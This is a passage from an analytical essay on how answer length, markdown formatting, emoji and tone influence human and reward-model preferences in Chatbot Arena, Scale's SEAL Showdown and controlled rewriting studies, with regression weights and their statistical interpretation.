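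### The August 2024 method

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* applied a similar correction to human votes. For each answer, it counted four style features: the length in tokens and the numbers of markdown headers, lists and bold phrases. It then expressed the difference between answers A and B on each feature as a proportion of their total:

(A − B) / (A + B)

On this measure, a 20-token difference counts as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens. For answers of similar length, the measure is about half the logarithm of the length ratio, and OpenAI's researchers had used that logarithm for Reddit summaries. The measure never exceeds 1, however long the longer answer is.

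The measure is less suitable for headers, because an answer with one header and an answer with ten both score 1 against an answer with none. The regression therefore can't show whether voters like one header but dislike many.

LMSYS "normalized" these proportions so that their weights would be comparable, and added them to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(strength of A − strength of B + γ₁ × length + γ₂ × lists + γ₃ × headers + γ₄ × bold)

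Each feature name stands for the scaled difference between A and B on that feature, and each γ is its weight. The regression estimates the weights and all the models' strengths together, choosing the values that best predict the votes. The length weight rises when a model does better than usual in battles where its answers are longer than usual compared with its opponent's. Being popular and wordy in general is not enough to raise it, because each model has its own strength in the regression.

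LMSYS fitted the regression with all four features, with markdown alone and with length alone:

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

### What the weights mean in votes

The post does not explain how LMSYS normalised the features. If LMSYS divided them by their standard deviations, as is usual, each weight gives the effect of a difference of one standard deviation. Between two equally strong models, the one whose answer is one standard deviation longer would then win with probability sigmoid(0.249), or 56.2%. The same difference would give 50.8% for lists, 50.6% for headers and 50.5% for bold text.

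Multiplying a weight by 400 and dividing by the natural logarithm of 10 (about 2.3) converts it to rating points. An increase of one standard deviation in length corresponds to about 43 points, and the same increase in headers to about 4.

The post does not give the standard deviation of the length measure, but suppose it is 0.25. A 250-word answer is then one standard deviation longer than a 150-word answer, because 100/400 = 0.25. A 600-word answer is two standard deviations longer than a 200-word one, and would win 62% of the time if nothing else differed.

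A weight per standard deviation can make a rare feature look less important than it is. If only a tenth of battles matched an answer with headers against one without, and the rest showed no difference in headers, the standard deviation would be about 0.32. Having headers would then amount to a difference of about three standard deviations and win 51.9% of votes, a small advantage but larger than the 50.6% for one standard deviation.

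### Why the markdown weights shrink

With markdown alone in the regression, lists have a weight of 0.111. When length is added, the weight falls to 0.031. Answers with more lists also tend to be longer, and when the regression has no term for length, the list weight includes some of length's effect. For small weights like these, the relation is roughly

weight without length ≈ weight with length + length weight × extra length that comes with the feature

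The weight on lists is 0.111 when the model omits length and 0.031 when it includes length. The difference is roughly the length weight, 0.249, multiplied by 0.32. If the features are in standard deviations, an answer that exceeds its opponent by one standard deviation in lists is also about a third of a standard deviation longer, when headers and bold text are equal. The figure is about 0.15 for bold text and 0.08 for headers. Adding markdown to the model lowers the length weight only from 0.267 to 0.249, because most of the variation in length has little to do with markdown.

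LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant style factor and that the markdown effects were "second order". This is a fair reading of the weights, but the markdown weights measure only how much more often an answer with more lists, for example, wins when it is no longer than its opponent. Chatbots often add words when they turn a paragraph into a list, and voters who like the result may not separate the list from the added length. The formula also gives a heading the same weight in a 60-word answer, where it is clutter, as in an 800-word answer, where it helps readers find their place. If voters like headings in long answers and dislike them in short ones, the average effect could be close to zero even though layout matters a great deal to them.

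### What happened to the ranking

In August 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, a small model from Elon Musk's company xAI, were tied for sixth place, but no longer tied once the ranking controlled for style.

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Markdown controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
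| Grok-2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Llama 3.1 405B stayed sixth overall with both controls, although LMSYS wrote that it rose substantially. On the harder prompts, it rose from fourth to third, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved from second to a tie for first, and GPT-4o-mini fell from fourth to eleventh.

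A small style effect can change a model's rank a lot. A model whose answers were typically half a standard deviation longer than its opponents' would lose about 22 points when LMSYS controlled for length. In the middle of the leaderboard, that can put it behind many competitors. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which describes the site's later ranking software, includes a sample leaderboard in which 32 points separate the third model from the tenth, though all the models on it are newer versions than those in the August 2024 ranking.

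GPT-4o-mini's fall supports the suspicion that its style had helped it, but the four features don't account for all of its success. Even with both controls, it tied for eleventh place with the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo and ranked above the January 2024 version. Its success may also come partly from refusing fewer requests. LMSYS mentioned that researchers could add words associated with refusals as a feature, but did not include them in this regression.

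### Length and better content

Anastasios Angelopoulos, who co-wrote the post, told the podcast Latent Space that the method can show which components of style contribute to human preference, and how. In the post, he and his colleagues were more careful, calling the analysis observational and warning that length might correlate with quality in ways they had not measured. On a reasoning question, for example, a model that works through the steps writes a longer answer and is also more likely to get it right. The regression does not measure whether answers are correct, so it can attribute votes to length that were actually due to the reasoning.

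Refusals may have the same effect. A refusal is usually short and usually loses to an answer, and each such loss raises the estimated length weight, even if the voter has no opinion about length. This could explain some of the rise in Claude's rating under style control, because the regression would count some of the votes Claude lost by refusing as votes lost by being brief. The post gives no figures on refusals, so it doesn't show how much of the rise they explain.

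Other errors could make voters' liking for length look weaker than it is. Voters who want a short answer can ask for one, and a model that follows the instruction then wins with fewer words. Padding could also make a long answer worse, so that it loses votes even if voters like length. LMSYS planned randomised trials of length and markdown to settle such questions, and other researchers have since compared answers with matched content.

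### Why one set of votes can't date a taste

Even a perfect estimate of the length weight would not show when voters acquired it. LMSYS estimated one weight for everyone. With w₀ again as the weight before any chatbot use and g as the change with exposure, that weight is roughly

w₀ + g × average exposure

Suppose the average voter had used chatbots for a year. A weight of 0.249 could mean that voters started with that weight and never changed. They could also have started at 0.10 and gained 0.149 over the year, or started at 0.35 and lost about 0.10 through wear-out. All three histories would produce the same votes in August 2024, so collecting more votes of the same kind would make the estimate of the total weight more precise but wouldn't show which history was right.

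To separate them, researchers would need to know how much chatbot text each voter had read. Arena's published data don't include this, and probably few of its voters were new to chatbots. Chiang and colleagues expected the site to attract mainly hobbyists and researchers eager to try the latest models. ChatGPT had been available for only 21 months by August 2024, so any taste these voters had acquired from it must have formed quickly.

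The number of votes a person has cast on Arena is a poor measure of how much they have used chatbots, since someone who votes once may still use ChatGPT every day. According to LMSYS, 316,372 people had voted by spring 2024, and the median voter had voted once. Frequent voters also seem to have had much the same preferences as the rest. When LMSYS gave each person equal weight instead of each vote, Llama 3's win rate went from 54.1% to 54.3% and Claude 3 Opus's from 61.9% to 62.1%. This comparison only covers which models people preferred, so frequent voters could still have given length a different weight.

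The voters also showed no obvious increase in the taste for length compared with OpenAI's earlier raters. If the length differences on Arena roughly follow a bell curve, a weight of 0.267 implies that the longer of two answers from equally strong models won about 55% of the time, about the same as for the Reddit summaries in 2020. This makes a large, rapid growth in the taste for length harder to believe, but the raters and the texts also differed, which could have hidden a change.

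Arena's *FAQ* shows that the site still uses style control. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emoji and emotional tone to the method, providing estimates from a second date. These could differ from the earlier estimates because different people voted or because the same people changed their minds.

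## Emoji, tone and later leaderboards, 2025 to 2026

By early 2025 chatbots had become more expressive. LMArena, the company that now ran Chatbot Arena, suspected that emoji and an upbeat tone might influence voters as much as length and layout did. In April 2025 it added both to its style-controlled regression and ran it again, which also gave a second estimate of the length weight, eight months after the first.

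### What emoji and tone were worth

LMArena counted the emoji in each answer and had Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, sort the chatbot's tone into five categories. "Very positive" meant extremely enthusiastic or cheerful, "neutral" meant calm and factual, and "negative" meant slightly dismissive or mildly critical. LMArena told Gemini to ignore the user's messages and the mood of the subject, so a calm answer about a funeral should have counted as neutral.

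LMArena fitted one regression with all the style features and another with only emoji and tone. The first column shows the August 2024 weights from LMSYS for comparison.

| Feature | August 2024 | April 2025, all features | April 2025, emoji and tone only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.2381 | – |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.0290 | – |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.0201 | – |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.0135 | – |
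| Emoji | – | -0.0039 | -0.0048 |
| Very negative tone | – | -0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Negative tone | – | -0.0428 | -0.0516 |
| Neutral tone | – | -0.0258 | -0.0463 |
| Positive tone | – | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Very positive tone | – | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |

The emoji weight is slightly negative and close to zero in both regressions. If LMArena scaled each feature by its standard deviation, one standard deviation more emoji lowered a model's rating by less than one point, while the same increase in length raised it by about 41. These votes show no reward for emoji once the regression accounts for tone, although people often assume that chatbots use emoji because voters reward them.

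That condition matters because LMArena published no regression that included emoji but not tone. Cheerful answers probably contain more emoji, and Gemini rated tone with the emoji left in. If emoji moved an answer from "positive" to "very positive", any votes they gained that way would be counted as an effect of tone. A developer who removed the emoji might therefore still lose votes if the answer then sounded flat.

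Tone itself had a small effect. The coefficient on a very positive tone falls from 0.0419 to 0.0285 when the regression controls for length and markdown, so about a third of the apparent advantage of very positive answers came from their length and formatting.

LMArena also reported how often each tone beat each of the others, with no adjustment for length or for which model wrote the answer. Each row gives the percentage of wins against the tone in the column:

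| Tone | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very negative | – | 65 | 54 | 40 | 43 |
| Negative | 35 | – | 36 | 29 | 22 |
| Neutral | 46 | 64 | – | 41 | 36 |
| Positive | 60 | 71 | 59 | – | 45 |
| Very positive | 57 | 78 | 64 | 55 | – |

Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but the regression suggests that tone accounts for little of this. If the neutral and very positive categories each had a standard deviation of 0.5, a very positive answer would beat a neutral one about 53% of the time when the models were equally strong and the answers had the same length and layout. Much of the remaining advantage probably came from better models also being more cheerful. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025), a preliminary economics paper that uses Arena's votes, found that newer models from OpenAI, Google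 and Meta were increasingly upbeat, while Anthropic's changed little.

Very negative answers did better than mildly negative ones and beat neutral ones slightly more than half the time. LMArena attributes this to some users asking for abuse, with requests such as "Roast me", and rewarding a chatbot that complies. Users are less likely to ask for a mildly dismissive answer, and some of those answers may have been refusals.

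### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 in the same month. The Maverick model it had entered on Arena, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, differed from the one it released to the public. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, LMArena described the entry as a model customised "to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the battles for the public to inspect, promised to add the public version to the site, and changed its policies for developers.

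LMArena described the experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 as models known for their strong stylistic and emotional appeal. Both fell in the ranking when the regression controlled for style, emoji and tone, while Claude 3.7, which had a more subdued style, rose.

Without style control, the experimental version still came ninth of about 50 models in a sample ranking that LMArena later computed from votes cast between April and July 2025. On a rival leaderboard that Scale AI launched that September, the public version came last of 13 models without style control and tied for twelfth with it. The gap between those results doesn't measure how much Meta's customisation helped, because the leaderboards had different voters and competing models.

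The episode suggests that a developer can tune a model to voters' tastes, but it reveals little about where those tastes came from. People who downloaded Llama 4 didn't get the version Meta had tuned for Arena, so that version could have shaped few people's tastes outside the site.

### Two length weights, eight months apart

The weight on length fell from 0.249 in August 2024 to 0.2381 in April 2025. Between equally strong models, an answer one standard deviation longer would have won 56.2% of the time in August and 55.9% in April. If voters' taste for length had been growing fast enough to double in a year, the weight would have reached about 0.415 by April. The weights on lists and bold text also fell, while the weight on headers rose slightly.

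This is weak evidence against a fast-growing taste. Arena did not follow the same people between the two dates, and a growing website attracts newcomers. If the voters behind each estimate had used chatbots for a year on average, the two weights would match even if every voter was steadily acquiring a taste for length. Neither post gives the dates of its votes. If LMArena's regression reused votes from 2024, they would have diluted any later change.

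The regression had also changed. Adding tone can lower the weight on length if cheerful answers tend to be longer, because the regression then attributes to tone some of the votes it would previously have attributed to length. LMArena did not publish a 2025 regression with only the four original features, which would have allowed a more direct comparison.

The largest change was in the answers. Caoui compared Arena votes from June to August 2024 with votes from April to July 2025. Answers doubled in length between the two periods. The average number of bold phrases rose from 6.23 to 17.95, the average number of bullet points rose from 5 to 14.5, and the share of answers with a positive tone rose from 12% to 18%.

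Arena's regression uses proportional length differences, so a 300-word answer against a 200-word one counts the same as 600 words against 400. If voters gave the same weight to proportional differences while answers doubled in length, an answer would have needed twice as many extra words to win the same number of votes. The weight on length, measured per hundred words, would then have halved, which looks like wear-out.

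The same numbers also fit an acquired taste. A reader whose ideal answer is 300 words long would have chosen 300 words over 200 in 2024, but 400 over 600 a year later, after lengths had doubled. Voters who still preferred the proportionally longer answer may have come to like longer answers, or they may just as easily have wanted 600 words all along and had few chances to choose them. A regression with a single weight for length can't distinguish these possibilities, because it doesn't estimate the length at which voters would stop wanting more.

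The scaling adds a further uncertainty. If LMArena divided the length measure by its standard deviation, the weight also depends on how much answers differed from each other in length. Suppose the standard deviation rose from 0.25 in 2024 to 0.30 in 2025. An unchanged weight would then mean that a given proportional difference in length affected votes about a sixth less. If the standard deviation instead fell to 0.20, the effect would have been a quarter larger.

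### Later Arena data

LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes the style weights as fairly stable over time, but shows them in a chart without giving the values. The post accompanied the release of 140,000 conversations and their votes, collected between 17 April and 25 July 2025. During that period, LMArena replaced the site's interface and the mix of prompts changed.

The average weight voters put on formatting can stay level while their taste changes, if they start asking different questions. Caoui found that bold text, tables and lists helped most when users wanted information or practical guidance. Between his two periods, information requests rose from 33% to 41% of English-language battles, and requests for practical guidance rose from 10% to 19%. This shift should have raised the average weight on formatting even if nobody's taste changed. If the average stayed level,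 voters may have cared slightly less about formatting on any given kind of question.

Caoui also estimated that users were 38% to 54% better off in July 2025 than a year earlier. More capable models accounted for 61% of the average user's gain, and features such as tone, readability and formatting accounted for the rest. His calculation changes the models on offer but keeps users' tastes fixed. If users had partly grown used to the new style, the estimate would overstate how much they would have valued that style in 2024.

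Style control became the default way to rank text models, presumably by 26 August 2025. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records an exception on that date for the search leaderboard, where style seemed to have different effects, and which went back to an ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking by default. Style control made it harder for a developer to climb the ranking by lengthening answers, but people voted as before, and a company that trained a model on their raw votes would still have rewarded length.

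Comparisons with 2026 will be even harder. Arena began removing about 10% of votes as duplicates in July 2025, and in September it began excluding people with statistically abnormal voting patterns. In May 2026 it added votes from people who had been chatting with a single model, whose prompts tended to be longer and harder. Any of these changes could make a new length weight differ from the 2025 one.

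### Predicting winners from style alone

In a personal project, Liu (2026) used the 140,000-vote release to test how well style alone predicts the winner. He computed 11 features for each answer, including word count, average sentence length, reading level, the numbers of headers, bullets and paragraphs, and scores for flattery and hedging. He then fitted a logistic regression to about 98,000 usable battles.

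The regression had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.656. This is the chance that a randomly chosen winning answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen losing answer, usually from a different battle. A useless score gives 0.5 and a perfect one gives 1. The share of battles that the regression predicts correctly is a separate measure, and would be about 61% if the scores of winners and losers follow bell curves of equal width.

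Liu also reports a McFadden R² of 0.044 and takes it to mean that style leaves about 96% of the variance in people's preferences unexplained. But McFadden R² measures the reduction in the regression's average penalty for wrong predictions, not the share of variance explained. Treating every battle as a coin flip gives a penalty of about 0.693 per battle, and knowing the style features lowers it to about 0.663. The other 96% is not all due to content, because people also vote inconsistently, which no set of features could predict.

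Word count was the strongest predictor, followed by bold text and paragraph structure. Answers with more bullets won slightly less often than answers that matched them on the other ten features. The flattery score had no detectable effect.

The weight on lists fell from 0.031 in 2024 to 0.0201 in early 2025, and Liu's later figure for bullets was slightly negative, while the number of bullets in a typical answer nearly tripled. This is weak evidence of wear-out, partly because Liu's method was different. He counted bullets and numbered lists separately, included the number of paragraphs, which rises when a writer breaks up text, and did not control for the strength of each model. A tenth bullet may also help less than a first, in which case the average weight would fall as answers filled up with bullets, even if readers' tastes stayed the same.

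Omitting model strength affects the estimate for length more. If better models write longer answers, a regression that doesn't account for which model wrote each answer will attribute some of their quality to length. To address this, Liu looked separately at battles between models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other. In these battles the weight on word count fell by 76%, from 0.58 to 0.14, while paragraph structure and bullets became relatively more important. The AUC for style fell to 0.585, equivalent to predicting about 56% of battles correctly under the same bell-curve assumption. Predicting from which model had the higher win rate gave an AUC of only 0.53.

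Style gives a modest advantage in battles between evenly matched models, but most of the outcome can't be predicted from Liu's features. Their AUC of 0.585 is too low to support his conclusion that formatting decides the winner of these battles and that the top of the leaderboard has become a beauty pageant.

The 76% fall probably also exaggerates how much of length's weight was due to quality. Liu matched models by win rate, which already includes any votes a model gains from long answers. If two models win equally often but one gets some of its wins from length, that model's content must be worse. Comparing the two then pairs longer answers with weaker content, which makes length look less valuable than it is. LMArena's method avoids this problem by estimating model strengths and style weights together. Its April 2025 length weight of 0.2381 lies between Liu's two figures, although the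 features and their scaling differ too much for an exact comparison.

### Scale's SEAL Showdown

All of these analyses rely on people who visited Arena. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard based on users of Scale's own chat application. They choose a model and talk to it about whatever they like. Occasionally the application offers a comparison of that model's next answer with another model's, with both names hidden, and the conversation continues from the answer the user prefers.

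Scale benefits commercially if people consider its leaderboard more representative than Arena's. Asplund's market analysis, *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, notes that Scale pays contractors to grade the output of AI models, while Arena gets visitors to do so for free and sells the resulting rankings and analytics to developers. Scale's policy also allows it to give outside parties data similar to Showdown's after 60 days. However, Scale has no obvious reason to exaggerate its users' liking for long answers.

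Showdown's users came mainly from Asia, North America and Europe. Their median age was 31, and 89% had been to college. About 60% had made three comparisons or fewer. Only 12.4% of their prompts were about coding, and most questions needed no more than a school or undergraduate education to answer.

The answer on the left won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens (about 1,500 words) shorter than the one on the right, and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. The two figures don't add up to 100% because users could also rate both answers as good or both as bad. Assuming the side made no difference, the longer answer won about 77% of the comparisons that had a winner.

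That is a large advantage, but 1,500 words is also a large difference. Spread evenly, the advantage is about 0.08 per hundred words on the Bradley-Terry scale, so an answer with 100 extra words would win 52% of the time. These are also raw win rates, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote some of the longest answers, may have won partly because it was a good model. After Scale controlled for length alone, it fell from first place to fourth, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from fifth to tenth.

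Showdown's users were in the middle of a conversation and presumably wanted an answer they could use, unlike a paid rater skimming two replies to someone else's question. These users preferred longer answers, so the artificial rating task is less likely to be the whole cause of the effect. But they still saw the answers side by side, which may make a long answer look more impressive than it would alone.

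Users also preferred answers with more formatting. Scale noticed that two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, often returned text without markdown to its application. Both ranked low, and controlling for markdown raised o3 from ninth place to fifth. On Arena, Caoui found tables in roughly 30% to 40% of the two models' answers, and o3 ranked above Gemini 2.5 Flash. On Showdown, o3 ranked four places below an earlier version of Flash, and still two places below it after Scale controlled for markdown. o3 may have lost votes on Showdown because it often answered in plain text, though the two sites' users also asked different questions.

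Preference also rose with loading time. Scale suggests that people may take a longer wait as a sign that the model is thinking harder, which would make waiting a cue to quality, like length. It acknowledges that an unmeasured factor could explain the result. Caoui reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Arena's votes. Among models with similar benchmark scores, voters liked reasoning models less, which he attributes to their slowness. Scale measured the delay, but Caoui had to infer its effect because Arena's data contain no loading times. Neither Scale nor Caoui randomly varied the delay while keeping the answer the same.

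### Preferring what one has just been reading

Because Showdown's comparisons interrupt a conversation, one answer comes from the model the user has been reading and the other from a replacement. Scale's regression included a term for any advantage to the current model, but Scale did not publish the estimate. In 2026, Arena began interrupting some one-to-one chats with a comparison between two randomly chosen models. It found that a model did better if it came from the same developer as the earlier answers, and it now corrects for this.

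Arena had found something similar in its 2025 data. After voting, visitors could continue the conversation with two new models, which both received the winning answer as context. Google's Gemini models won less often in these later rounds, but the drop was much smaller when the previous winner was also a Gemini model.

Reading a style for a few minutes might make it more attractive, which would be a taste acquired very quickly. But people who chose Gemini in one round may have already liked its style, and users of one-to-one chats had picked the model themselves. LMArena suggests another explanation, that Gemini models write better answers when a Gemini model wrote the earlier text. Researchers could test the effect of reading by randomly assigning people a plain or heavily formatted chatbot for the first few answers, then showing everyone the same prepared pair of final answers, so that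 any difference between the groups' choices would come from what they had just read.

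## Comparisons that hold the content of answers fixed

The Arena regressions cannot separate a preference for length from a preference for the extra facts in longer answers. Researchers can test this by comparing two versions of an answer that give the same information and differ only in length or layout. If the preference disappears, it was mostly a response to substance. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues showed people such pairs in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025). Participants usually preferred the more structured version when structure differed, but the shorter version when length differed.

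### Chosen and rejected answers

Most preference data does not hold the content of answers fixed. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, looked for seven patterns in answers that raters had chosen or rejected: length, bold text, lists, emoji, exclamation marks, links and an "affirmative" opening such as "Sure". The human choices came from 49,865 Arena votes. GPT-4's choices came from AlpacaEval, where it had compared 258 models' answers with its own. Except for length, the figures are the percentage of answers that contain each pattern.

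| Pattern | People chose | People rejected | GPT-4 chose | GPT-4 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length (words) | 192 | 160 | 325 | 239 |
| Bold text | 7.6 | 4.5 | 42.8 | 16.8 |
| Lists | 38.8 | 31.7 | 61.7 | 50.0 |
| Emoji | 0.73 | 0.62 | 1.99 | 1.40 |
| Exclamation marks | 18.5 | 15.8 | 23.3 | 21.8 |
| Links | 1.20 | 1.08 | 1.58 | 1.32 |
| Affirmative opening | 7.3 | 6.5 | 10.1 | 9.1 |

The answers people chose were 20% longer on average than those they rejected. The other percentages can be roughly converted to win rates. If the formatting of the two answers were independent, an answer with a list would have beaten one without about 58% of the time, and an answer with bold text would have beaten one without about 63% of the time. Answers to the same question probably tend to have similar formatting, in which case the true rates are higher.

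Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 favors answers with emoji or links and that people do not. But in their table, people also chose such answers slightly more often than they rejected them. The difference is about 55 answers for emoji and 60 for links, out of nearly 50,000, so it is weak evidence either way.

The GPT-4 columns are also a poor measure of how much more style affects GPT-4's choices than people's. One answer in every AlpacaEval pair comes from the same GPT-4 baseline. If that baseline uses a lot of bold text and usually wins because its answers are better, bold text will be common among the chosen answers even if it has no effect on the judge's choices.

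Votes from Compar:IA, a French site similar to Arena, suggest that bold text matters more than other formatting. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) estimates that an increase of one standard deviation in bold text goes with 19% higher odds of winning, compared with 9% for headers and 7% for lists. These figures rise to 27%, 22% and 17% without an adjustment for other kinds of formatting, because heavily formatted answers tend to combine several kinds. On Arena in 2024, however, bold text had the smallest weight of the features LMSYS measured.

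### What NVIDIA asked its annotators to prefer

Paid annotators also chose longer answers, even though their instructions gave them a small reason not to. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA collected about 40,000 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators. The preferred answers were 8.7% longer on general tasks and 19.4% longer on programming tasks. General answers averaged 1,734 characters, so the 8.7% difference is about 25 words.

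NVIDIA's guidelines told annotators to put helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity. Length was usually supposed to have no direct effect on the ranking, except that annotators should slightly prefer the shorter of two answers they considered tied. Annotators who followed these rules and still chose longer answers probably found something useful in the additional text. For programming tasks, NVIDIA also asked them to check whether the code had enough explanatory comments, which may explain part of the larger gap.

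In the same guidelines, NVIDIA told annotators to generally prefer answers made more readable by paragraphs, lists or tables. A preference for formatting in this dataset would therefore partly reflect this instruction rather than the annotators' own tastes.

Annotators also wrote a sentence or two to justify each choice. Wang and colleagues searched these justifications for keywords and found that 31% mentioned length or detail and 49% mentioned correctness. Their keywords for length include "detailed", "comprehensive" and "thorough" as well as "long". An annotator who calls an answer thorough may mean that it covers the question or that it looks long, so asking people for their reasons doesn't separate length from substance either.

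### Rewriting an answer in both directions

Bharadwaj and colleagues took 100 one-sentence questions from Arena and had GPT-4o answer each one. They then told GPT-4o to lengthen each answer, and then to shorten the long version, changing nothing else each time. They compared the long version with this new short version instead of with the original.

The second rewrite guards against side effects of the first. A language model that rewrites a text may also smooth its phrasing or shift its tone. If raters had compared a rewritten long version with an untouched short one, they might have chosen the long one for its smoother phrasing. Rewriting both versions makes such changes more likely to cancel out.

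Bharadwaj and colleagues similarly built pairs of answers to test the effect of structure, and others for jargon, flattery and vagueness. Their appendix has an instruction to remove flattery where the instruction to remove structure should be, which is probably a misprint. If the researchers used that instruction, both answers in a "structure" pair may have kept their lists.

The raters for length and structure came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. They lived in the United States or the United Kingdom and had passed Prolific's assessment for AI tasks. Three people judged each pair, and the majority verdict counted. Each rater could choose either version or declare a tie, and had to justify the choice in writing.

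People preferred the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, which matches 30 of the 89 pairs with a clear majority. The margin of error runs from about 24% to 44%, so the raters as a group leaned towards the shorter version. Reward models in the same study preferred the more structured version 89.5% of the time, and people preferred it about as often.

### Why the shorter version won

When content could vary, earlier raters chose the longer text somewhat more than half the time. The simplest explanation for the reversal is that those raters valued the extra information in the longer text, whereas the longer version shown to Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters added none.

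However, the rewriting may have made the long versions unusually bad. The paper's example starts with a short sentence about how regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. In the longer version, the first two benefits become "enhanced cardiovascular system functionality" and "muscular fortification". Raters could dislike that prose without minding its length. The longer version also adds some information, including examples of aerobic exercise and a daily minimum of 30 minutes, so the content isn't quite fixed.

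The raters also agreed very little about length. Bharadwaj and colleagues count a unanimous verdict as full agreement and a two-to-one verdict as two-thirds. On this scale, agreement on the length pairs was 71.9%, while three people flipping coins would score 75% on average. Raters could also declare a tie, which lowers the score expected by chance, so they weren't necessarily worse than chance, but many of them evidently found neither version much better than the other. Agreement on structure was higher, at 80.7%.

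The written justifications may also have mattered. Raters who have to explain their choice are more likely to notice that the longer version adds no content, and so to stop treating length as a sign of quality. The result is therefore evidence against a strong preference for length itself, but people who skim two answers could still judge quality by length.

### How strong the preference for structure is

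Structure had the opposite result. Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 comparisons from Skywork, a dataset that developers use to train reward models. When only one of the two answers contained a list, that answer won 65.5% of the time. The preference was stronger when both answers had the same content, so better content doesn't fully explain it.

The two figures may describe different kinds of raters, though. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the Skywork choices to people, but Wang and colleagues say the dataset combines some collections that people labelled with others that language models labelled.

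A rate near 90% is also a poor measure of how much people care. Given two copies of a novel at the same price, nearly every buyer might take the one with the nicer cover, though few would pay much more for it. Similarly, raters comparing two equally informative answers don't have to weigh a list against a missing fact, so even a mild preference can decide nearly every choice. This helps explain why the preference for structure is so consistent here, while lists had only a small weight in Arena's votes, where content varied.

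Majority voting also makes the figure more lopsided. If each rater had an 80% chance of choosing the structured version, the majority of three would choose it about 90% of the time. The instructions may have added to the effect, since participants were asked to pay close attention to both content and formatting.

Researchers could measure how strong the preference is by removing facts from the formatted version until raters switched to the plain one. If raters switched as soon as one useful detail was missing, the preference would matter little in ordinary use. If they still chose the formatted version after several omissions, a chatbot trained on their choices could become less informative while winning more votes.

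### The same text on a different screen

Rewriting an answer always risks changing its content, but a website can show the same text in two ways. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) compares votes for stored answers when they unfolded gradually on the screen and when they appeared all at once. The same text from the same model won 57% of its decisive votes when it unfolded and 29% when it appeared at once. Differences in content can't explain this gap, so presentation can greatly affect votes.

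How long an answer took to appear had no detectable effect on votes, although Scale AI reported a benefit and Caoui inferred a penalty. In everyday ChatGPT use, however, people were less likely to send another message after a slow reply.

These results are about timing, but researchers could test layout just as precisely by showing the same complete sentences either as paragraphs or with a bullet before each sentence. Keeping the sentences whole is important because writers who turn prose into bullets often drop words such as "because" and "although", which removes part of the argument.

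Such a test should measure reading time and comprehension as well as preference. Morkes and Nielsen's 1997 web study suggests that many readers would find a fact faster in the bulleted version, which would give them a practical reason to like it. If readers preferred bullets without reading faster or understanding more, they would be responding to the look of the page or using it as a sign of quality. Readers might also prefer bullets but understand less, for instance because they skim the list and miss how its items relate. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured only preference, so their result fits all three possibilities.

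### Why a model's bias can exceed its raters'

Researchers often test preference models, such as reward models and chatbots that act as judges, in place of people because it is cheaper. Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%, so the two must have differed on at least a quarter of the length pairs. Across all five features, the models' choices differed from the human majority's 39.4% of the time. On average, the presence of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

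For structure, people and models disagreed on about 13% to 15% of pairs. If each had picked the structured version 89.5% of the time regardless of the question, they would have disagreed on 19%. Most of their agreement therefore comes from both nearly always choosing structure, and it doesn't show that the models can predict when people would rather have prose.

Zhang and colleagues tested preference models on even closer pairs. They used 200 pairs for each pattern, each made by removing the pattern from an answer and leaving the rest unchanged. The first version of their paper gives a similar example from AlpacaEval, in which two models were asked to choose a news category for a headline about a Banksy exhibition. Both answered "Arts & Culture", one of them in bold, and the judge preferred the bold answer.

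GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with a list 75.75% of the time. Among the other six models, preference for bold ranged from 37.5% to 99.25%, and for emoji from 15% to 97.25%. These models can't all be close to people's average preference for emoji, so a researcher who inferred human taste from one of them could reach very different conclusions depending on the model.

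Part of the difference between models and people comes from how researchers count preferences. They record a reward model as preferring whichever answer it scores higher, however small the gap. Suppose people pick the bulleted version of an otherwise identical answer 60% of the time. A reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will score the bulleted version 0.41 points higher, because sigmoid(0.41) is about 60%. It will do this for every such pair, so researchers will record that the model prefers bullets 100% of the time.

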